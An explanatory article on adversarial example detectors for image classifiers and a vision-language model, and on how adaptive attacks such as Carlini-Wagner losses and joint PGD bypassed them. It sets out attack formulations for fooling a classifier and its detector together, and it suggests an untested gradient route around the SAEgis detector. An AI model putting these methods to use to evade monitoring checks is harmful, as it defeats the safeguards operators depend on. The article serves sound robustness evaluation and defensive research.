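# Adversarial example detectors and how they were bypassed

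## What an adversarial example detector is and how it is attacked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. An adversarial example detector is a rule or a second model that scores each input and rejects it when the score crosses a limit. Most work on detectors concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers began proposing many detectors around 2016, and other researchers have since bypassed many of them.

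The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

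*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a barely perceptible change that flips the label. Usage has drifted since, and Goodfellow, who coined the term while working on that paper, came to prefer a definition that doesn't require the change to be small (Goodfellow, 2018). Work on detectors mostly uses the narrow sense, in which the change stays within a small limit.

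### Measuring a small change

To define a "small" change, researchers treat an image as a list of pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and use a norm to measure the distance between the original $x$ and the altered version $x'$. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so it can stay small even if every pixel changes slightly. The less common L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Distortion is the size of the change that an attack actually made.

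Nearly all the reported numbers come from three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet holds much larger photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of a 0.007 change to the way many small changes add up. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, so steps of 0.007 shift the sum by nearly 1,900 times $m$. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions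 mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

### From correct labels to rejection

The obvious defense is a classifier that labels the altered image correctly. Two attempts at this, and the way they fell short, explain much of the later interest in detection, and following them takes a little notation. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

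$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits already gives a confidence of 99.3%.

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the 2014 experiments, it cut one MNIST network's error rate on fast, single-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, noted that slower, multi-step attacks usually still fooled models trained this way, and compared the process to whack-a-mole.

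Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, at first seemed to do much better. It reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then attacked distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and succeeded every time. They also explained why earlier attacks had failed. During training, the method divides the logits by a constant, 100 in their experiments, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. At test time the logits are no longer divided, so the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the image would alter the output fastest) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attacks relied on this gradient, so they failed even though adversarial examples still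 existed.

Another reason hiding the gradient is a poor defense is transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separately built network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model with usable gradients, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original model.

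By 2017, results on classifying adversarial examples correctly were discouraging. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported the best result of that year in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where they trained networks against a much stronger attack. Under attack, their networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10.

An adversarial example detector only has to flag a tampered image, not recover its correct label, and in many settings refusing to answer does less harm than answering wrongly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the turn to detection as a direct response to failed attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly. They collected ten detection schemes from seven papers, most of them less than a year old. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is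 (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, argues that the still prevailing view of detection as the easier task is largely mistaken.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) \geq \tau$, the system rejects the input; otherwise it returns the classifier's label. In the detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), for example, the score comes from a small network that is attached to one of the classifier's inner layers and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. Other detectors use a distance, a density or a measure of disagreement between predictions. For some of these, a low score is suspicious, so the system rejects inputs that score below the threshold instead.

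At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Suppose a detector gives ten clean images the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.72, and ten adversarial images the scores 0.18, 0.35, 0.47, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97.

| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
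|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 100% |

Only the threshold changes from row to row. Lowering it catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs, and because the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold catches every attack without rejecting some clean inputs. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and the toy detector above gets 0.88.

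In practice, the trade-off between catching adversarial images and rejecting clean ones can be poor. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and tested it against a strong attack that was not designed to evade it. The best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones. If ten in every 10,000 images were adversarial, this detector would flag about eight of them and about 2,800 clean images.

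### The two standard attacks

Most evaluations rely on one of two attacks, which search for different things. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the budget as given and does as much damage as it can inside it. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label $y$, and starts from a random point within the budget. Under the L-infinity norm each step is

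$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 under a budget of 8 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. With steps of 2, it can reach the limit in four steps, and further steps in the same direction have no effect. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, and it produced the panda image that GoogLeNet labeled a gibbon.

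Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD does. But their evidence comes from classifiers without detectors, and adding a detector changes what the attacker must optimize.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the 2016 paper on defensive distillation, turns the problem around. It fixes the outcome, a wrong label $t$ that the attacker has chosen, and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In its L2 form it solves

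$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the highest of the other logits minus the target's logit, so it turns negative once the target is ahead. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. The attack barely changes the image and fails to flip the label if $c$ is too small, and it distorts the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a binary search over $c$, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimization steps each. For randomly chosen targets, the average L2 distortion was 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.33 changes each value by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

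The setting $\kappa$ controls the confidence of the wrong answer. If the target's logit is 9 and the runner-up's is 6, then with $\kappa = 0$ the loss is already at its minimum, and further optimization only makes the change smaller. With $\kappa = 10$, the loss can still fall until the gap reaches 10. High-confidence examples require more distortion, but they transfer better. Between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at around $\kappa = 20$.

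Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than that figure suggests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even the best typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. The MNIST experiment used two networks of the same design on an easy task, with no cap on the distortion.

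PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label is wrong, so the model often ends up with a confidence in the wrong class that clean images rarely reach. The Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$ stops just past the decision boundary, the surface where one label changes to another, and a little random noise is often enough to push the image back across. Tramèr and colleagues point out that both behaviors make the examples easy to spot. A detector can therefore do very well against both attacks by picking up side effects of how they search. An attacker who knows this can aim for a wrong label with a confidence and a distance from the boundary that are typical of clean images.

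### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. The usual scheme divides attacker knowledge into three levels. Carlini and Wagner adapted it from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues and used it in 2017, when they bypassed all ten detectors they collected.

A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. To test a detector against this attacker, the evaluator makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone and counts how many the detector rejects. Any useful detector should pass this test.

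A perfect-knowledge attacker, also called a white-box attacker, knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including their parameters, and designs the attack against both. An attack designed against a specific defense is called an adaptive attack.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. The attacker trains a copy on other data, runs a white-box attack on the copy, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples also fooling the original detector.

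The levels are nested, so an evaluator may not need to test all of them. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, the attacker needs no further knowledge. If a competent perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will fail too.

### The attacker's double task

Against a bare classifier, an attacker needs a wrong label within the budget. A detector adds a condition, and the altered image $x'$ now has to satisfy all of these at once, where $C(x')$ is the label that the classifier returns:

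$$\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon, \qquad C(x') \neq y, \qquad s(x') < \tau$$

An altered image that fools the classifier is caught if it scores above the threshold, and one that scores below the threshold is harmless if the classifier still labels it correctly. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". He counts it as robust on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. The first requirement rules out a detector that rejects everything. The second means that the attacker needs only one altered version that the detector accepts and mislabels.

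To find such a point, the attacker can fold the detector into the search. A simple way is to add a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(\ell(x') + \max(s(x') - \tau, \, 0)\right)$$

The new term is zero once the score falls to the threshold $\tau$, so it doesn't push the score any lower. In practice, the attacker aims slightly below $\tau$ for safety. The attacker can also work in stages, first fooling the classifier and then lowering the score while keeping the wrong label.

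Either version may fail at first. The step that lowers the score may bring back the correct label, or one term may be so much larger than the other that no value of $c$ balances them. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector appear far more robust than it was, and they considered constructing a good loss the hardest part of the attack.

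## Neural networks trained to spot attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate adversarial examples and train a neural network to tell them apart from clean images. Three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 work this way. The other seven use statistical tests, dimensionality reduction, blurring or randomness.

Carlini and Wagner began each test with a zero-knowledge attack, then wrote a loss function for that detector and attacked with full knowledge of it. They tried a limited-knowledge attack only where the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the full-knowledge attack had succeeded. They mainly measured the average L2 distortion of successful attacks, which they compared with the distortion needed without a detector.

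Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they existed. Against the tailored attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Only three of the ten had public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the rest. A poorly rebuilt detector could look weaker than the original.

### Three learned detectors

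Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier with $N$ classes, generated adversarial examples for it, and labeled all of them $N+1$. Then they trained a new network on the clean and adversarial images together. For MNIST, the new network has eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for "adversarial". In one experiment, the extra class lowered average accuracy on clean data by 0.2%.

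In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label each input image as clean or adversarial.

The detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* is also a separate network, but it takes its input from one of the classifier's hidden layers instead of from the image. Metzen and colleagues first trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and froze it. They then generated one adversarial example per training image and trained the detector on the clean and adversarial images together. They hoped such a detector could let a partly autonomous system, such as a car, hand control to a person when someone might be manipulating its input.

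The best layer to attach the detector to depends on the attack. Metzen and colleagues used a middle layer for most attacks but a later one for DeepFool, which steps toward the nearest decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, treats this as a limitation because a defender might need several detectors for different attacks, or even for different settings of one attack. Another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), likewise describes how a binary detector may fail to generalize to types of attack missing from its training data.

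On MNIST, the detectors did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner trained both image-based detectors on examples from their own attack and then attacked new images. The extra-class network flagged 98.5% of the attacks and correctly classified half of the rest. The binary detector caught 98%. Both detectors caught attacks aimed at a chosen label even when trained only on attacks that accepted any wrong label.

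The detectors did much worse on CIFAR-10. To catch 70% of attacks, the image-based detectors had to reject 40% of clean images, though neither team had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10. The hidden-layer detector caught 99% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or with JSMA, an early attack that changes only a few pixels. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught only 81%, with a 28% false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very difficult to train and tried several optimizers and settings, so a better training method might have improved its results somewhat.

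### Attacking classifier and detector as one network

The Carlini-Wagner attack works on the extra-class network without modification, because the network is a single classifier with $N+1$ outputs and the attack can target any of the first $N$. The attack must raise the target class's logit above all the others, including the one for "adversarial". It succeeded every time on MNIST.

A separate detector has its own output, which the attacker has to combine with the classifier's. Carlini and Wagner did this by defining a new function $G$ that behaves like a classifier with $N+1$ classes. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Then

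$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(1 + Z_D(x)\right) \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

For example, suppose a classifier with two classes produces logits of 4 and 1. If the detector's output is +0.5, the third output of $G$ is 1.5 × 4 = 6. This is the largest of the three outputs (4, 1, 6), so $G$ labels the input "adversarial". If the detector's output is −0.5, the third output is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The largest of the outputs (4, 1, 2) is now the first, so $G$ assigns class 1, as the classifier would without a detector.

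Suppose the attacker wants class 2. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest competing output minus the target's output. At (4, 1, 6), the loss is 5 and the highest competitor is "adversarial", so the attack focuses on fooling the detector. At (4, 1, 2), the loss is 3 and the highest competitor is class 1, so the attack focuses on fooling the classifier. If the logits become 1 and 4 while the detector's output stays at −0.5, the outputs are (1, 4, 2) and the attack succeeds because class 2 is highest. A single loss therefore covers both tasks, and the attack always focuses on whichever competing output is highest.

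The multiplication keeps the third output on the same scale as the logits, so one value of the constant $c$ can work throughout the search. The formula assumes the highest logit is positive. With a highest logit of −4 and a detector output of +0.5, the third output would be −6, and the flag would have no effect. An attacker can avoid this by adding the same number to every logit, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

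With full knowledge, the attacks got past all three detectors at little extra cost:

| Detector | Dataset | Average L2 distortion without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Binary network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Hidden-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

Even after the 34% increase, the distortion is too small for anyone to notice. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.227 changes each value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The two image-based detectors raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 by less than 5%.

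Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. To test the extra-class network, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one network on each half, and gave the attacker only one of them. Adversarial examples made for that network fooled the second network 98% of the time, at an average distortion of 5.3. Between two classifiers without the extra class, attacks transferred at the same rate with a distortion of 5.1. Transferring an attack requires far more distortion than attacking a known network, but almost none of the increase is due to the detector. In the test of the hidden-layer design, also on MNIST, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Low-confidence examples transferred between detectors 84% of the time, and high-confidence ones 98% of the time with 28% more distortion.

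Carlini and Wagner ranked detectors built from neural networks as the least effective of all those they studied. They reasoned that if an adversarial example can fool one network, it is not surprising that it can fool two. But they had trained all three detectors on adversarial examples prepared in advance, none of which were designed to evade the detector.

### Training the detector against attacks on itself

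The obvious reply is to let the attacker target the detector during training. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* already contains a version of this. Its attack combines two losses, $J_{\text{cls}}$ for the classifier and $J_{\text{det}}$ for the detector, with a weight $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. At each step, it moves every pixel value by

$$\alpha \left[ (1-\sigma) \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}) \right]$$

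where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\sigma = 0$ the attack ignores the detector, and with $\sigma = 1$ it ignores the classifier. Metzen and colleagues ran this attack afresh on each batch of training images, altered each image with probability one half, and drew $\sigma$ at random. The detector and the attack keep adapting to each other, so the process could have gone in circles, but in practice training was stable.

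Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of this detector on attacks prepared in advance, so their results don't show how the hardened version would have performed. But the attack used for hardening has a weakness. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a pixel value moves by a full step if the two gradients agree on the direction and doesn't move at all if they disagree, even if one matters much more than the other. A detector trained against a weak attack can learn to resist that attack without resisting stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in several defenses that include adversarial training. When the training attack didn't reliably find adversarial examples, the model failed against stronger attacks.

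Yin and colleagues (2020) extended the idea by training one detector per class. The detector for "dog" should give a high score to clean pictures of dogs and a low score to everything else, including pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to raise the dog score. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, training raises $h_y(x)$, the correct class's detector score. For every other class $i$, it lowers the highest value of $h_i(x + \delta)$ that an attack can find with a change $\delta$ within the budget.

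They used these detectors in two systems. In the "integrated" classifier, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the system rejects the image if that label's detector scores it below a threshold. The "generative" classifier uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially believed that this defense would resist their attacks. Its components are simple, and Yin and colleagues had tested the full system with an attack designed for it. But that attack's loss could target the wrong detector. Against the integrated classifier, the attack first changed the label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, while the system checks only the detector for the label the classifier chose. Suppose the attack has changed the label of a cat picture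 to "dog", and the system rejects images that score below 0. The dog detector gives −1 and the truck detector −0.5. The attack works on the truck score because it is higher, and may raise it to 2. The system then checks the dog score, which is still −1, and rejects the image. The attack has used part of its limited perturbation on a score that doesn't affect the decision.

The loss against the generative classifier had a worse flaw. It was also the highest score among the wrong classes, but fooling this system requires a wrong class to score higher than the correct one. If the correct class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1, adding 5 to both scores raises the loss from 1 to 6 but leaves the label correct. An attack could therefore maximize this loss without fooling the system, even with an unlimited budget.

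Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class $t$ in advance and maximized

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} Z(x')_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i & \text{while this lead is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. The attack first gives class $t$ a narrow lead in the classifier, then raises the score of the one detector that the system will check. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value and a false positive rate of 5%, this cut the integrated classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. A similar loss, with detector scores in place of logits, cut the generative classifier's from 55% to 37%.

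Neither figure is zero, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower them much. Doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points took off only about one more percentage point. Yin and colleagues had also shown that changing an image without limit to raise a detector's score produces a recognizable picture of that detector's class. Fooling such a detector may therefore require changing what the picture shows, which is hard to do with a small change. Still, 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector. This may be partly because each detector saw only clean pictures of its own class during training, so it never learned to keep its score high when those pictures were attacked. Tramèr and colleagues suggested training all the detectors on attacked images.

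### RADAR and its near-perfect scores

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) reported far better results for a simpler design called RADAR. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains one binary detector on images made with orthogonal projected gradient descent, an attack that tries to fool both the classifier and the detector without letting progress against one undo progress against the other. The tests covered six detector architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed street numbers) and 50 ImageNet classes. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range.

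Before training with RADAR, the detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.00 against plain PGD attacks on the classifier. Against the joint attack, their average AUC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on the other two datasets. An AUC of 0 means the detectors rated nearly every adversarial image as cleaner than nearly every clean one. At a false positive rate of 5%, the joint attack succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN and ImageNet. After training with RADAR, the average AUC was at least 0.98 on every dataset, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and essentially never on the others.

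Lapid and colleagues attacked the detector itself, but there are good reasons to doubt that they attacked it hard enough. One of their two joint attacks was the one used in training, and the other was a closely related attack from the same earlier paper. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.03, almost half of the total change allowed, which left little room for fine adjustment.

The attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. A larger budget can never lower the success rate of a competent attack, because an attacker who may change each value by 16/255 may also submit any image found within a smaller limit. Yet the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at some smaller budgets, compared with at most 5% at the full budget. Probably the detector had learned to recognize changes of the size it trained on, and the attack kept making changes of that size. The success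 rates at 16/255 therefore understate how often an attacker could succeed, at least for some of the detectors.

Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss now leveled off after a few steps, at values orders of magnitude higher than before, and took this as a sign of resilience. They may be right, but an attack also stalls when the gradient stops being useful, as happened with defensive distillation, and they didn't test any attacks that work without gradients.

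They compare RADAR with earlier detectors and report a "robust accuracy" of 99.8% for RADAR at 8/255, against 0% for Dense Layer Analysis, another learned detector, under the orthogonal attack. The 99.8% can't be the share of images that the whole system handles correctly, because none of the classifiers labeled more than 95% of clean images correctly.

### A verifier that gives its own opinion

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports more modest results and tests its detector more convincingly. It keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and also assigns probabilities to the ordinary classes. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. For example, if the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the suspicion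 score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold for this score, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

During training, a seven-step PGD attack pushes the classifier toward a wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. The verifier then learns to give the attacked image its correct label. This makes it close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, with the usual lower accuracy on clean images. The verifier was 85.7% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier.

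The attack's third goal, which gives the "signature-guided" method its name, is to make the altered image resemble the wrong class internally too. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 hidden activations that best separate genuine images of that class from adversarial examples aimed at it. The attack tries to bring the activations selected for the wrong class close to their typical values for genuine images of that class.

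For the evaluation, they attacked the classifier and the verifier jointly, with 80 steps instead of seven. They did the same for the classifier and each of four simpler detectors, such as one that uses only the classifier's confidence. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector let through.

| Dataset | Verifier, L-infinity attack (PGD) | Four simpler detectors, L-infinity attack | Verifier, L2 attack |
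|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 98–100% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 97–99% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 99.7–100% | 38% |

Two other L-infinity attacks that the verifier had not trained on gave nearly the same results as PGD. The verifier is clearly better than the simpler detectors, but it still misses more than half of the attacks of the kind it trained on. It may do worse against a real attacker, because every attack in the evaluation had to reach a particular wrong label. A real attacker could try all nine wrong labels and submit whichever works, as Tramèr and colleagues did against the per-class detectors.

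The L2 attack, a variant of Carlini-Wagner with a budget of 3.0, nearly always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, partly because its budget was large. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only about 1.7, so the L2 attacker could make a larger total change as well as distribute it differently. The verifier did better on STL-10, possibly because its images are 96 by 96 pixels at full size, which spreads the same budget over more values.

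Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Practically all of the protection came from adversarial training. Without it, the share of PGD attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to 99.8% in one comparison. Removing the signatures slightly lowered the share, from 57% to 51%, so the signatures made the verifier a somewhat worse detector, though they improved its accuracy on clean images.

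### Detectors that have faced weaker tests

A detector that uses a classifier's hidden layers stops working when someone replaces the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to reuse such a detector with a new classifier. Their detector condenses each of four hidden layers into a list of 128 numbers, compares the lists, and computes a score from the lists and their similarities. For a new classifier, they keep the part that computes the score and train only small networks that translate the new hidden layers into the format that the detector uses. The old classifier also has to keep running, because the translation uses its hidden layers as a reference.

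The transfer works reasonably well. Across three datasets and three pairs of classifiers, the adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation. When only 1% of the training data was available for the new classifier, training from scratch was better.

All of these figures come from attacks on the classifier and the detector together, but the detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier. An AUC of 0.877 is suspiciously high given what happened to earlier detectors trained that way. A single-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.836, while a 100-step attack left it at 0.912. Some of the single-step images may not have fooled the classifier, which the AUC doesn't measure. Even so, the result is odd, because a 100-step attack should evade a detector better than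 a single-step one.

The loss may explain this. It adds the classifier's error to the detector's error with equal, fixed weights, and the classifier's error has no upper limit. Suppose the classifier is already wrong, with a loss of 5, and the detector clearly flags the input, with a raw output of 4. Pushing the classifier's loss to 15 improves the total by 10 but achieves nothing. Lowering the detector's output from 4 to −1 would evade detection but improves the total by only about 3.7. An attack with many steps can therefore use most of them to make a wrong label more confident, much like the attack that wasted its budget on the truck detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain to be tried. Their comparison between ways of transferring a detector may well be valid, but the AUC is weak evidence of security.

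Researchers have also built learned detectors for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector called SAEgis for one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. This autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 64 active at once.

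The researchers run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model and select the 256 autoencoder features whose activity increases most on the adversarial ones. They don't train the autoencoder itself on attacks. For a new image, the detector computes the average number of selected features active per image token (one of the pieces into which the model divides a picture). It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold that only about 2% of clean images should cross.

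The best version combines three layers. It caught 97% of adversarial images on average when the test images came from the same dataset as the images used to select features. When they came from a different dataset, such as medical scans instead of ordinary photographs, it still caught 96%, and 93% of the images it flagged were adversarial. A simpler detector that compares the model's full activations caught nearly all adversarial images in that setting, but only 71% of the images it flagged were adversarial.

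As in 2017, detection depended on the choice of layer. In one test, the researchers selected features with an older attack and then tried a newer one. A detector on the layer that passes visual information to the language model caught 35% of the new attacks, while one on the first vision layer caught 91%.

None of the three attacks in these experiments was designed to evade the detector, so they test it only against a zero-knowledge attacker. The count of active features changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, but an attacker could instead penalize the sum of the 256 activations in the loss, since that sum does have a useful gradient. The paper doesn't report such an attack. The extra-class network also caught more than 98% of attacks on MNIST in this kind of test, but it stopped none once the attacker took it into account.

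## Statistical tests on pixels and hidden features

A network trained to spot attacks can only learn from the attacks in its training data. Statistical detectors instead measure a property that clean images share and flag inputs that lack it. Their designers hope that every attack disturbs this property, including ones not yet invented. Five of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017 use this approach.

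### Principal components of the input image

Three of the five use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image with a new set of coordinates. The first component is the direction in pixel space along which the training images vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 components, and the last ones describe combinations of pixels that hardly vary across the training images.

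Suppose images had only two pixels, whose values were nearly always equal. The first principal component would be their overall brightness and the second would be their difference. An attacker who raises one pixel by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01 barely changes the picture. But if the difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.001, this change shifts it by 20 standard deviations.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on this effect. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training images, then used the variance among the last coordinates as the score (from the 700th onward for MNIST, and from the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10). The detector's AUC was 1.00 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.00 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.93 against an iterative attack.

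Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They wanted the score $v$ of an adversarial image to stay within one standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clean average $\mu$, so they added two terms to the attacker's loss:

$$-\log(\mu + \sigma - v) - \log(v - \mu + \sigma)$$

These terms grow without limit as the score approaches either end of the allowed range. With them, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

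Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result and looked for its cause. The digits in MNIST sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist largely of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training data. Typical attacks change the border pixels slightly, because nothing keeps those pixels at zero. If a component has a standard deviation of $10^{-15}$, a change of 0.01 is ten trillion standard deviations. Every fast gradient sign image on MNIST in Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average, which hinted at this problem.

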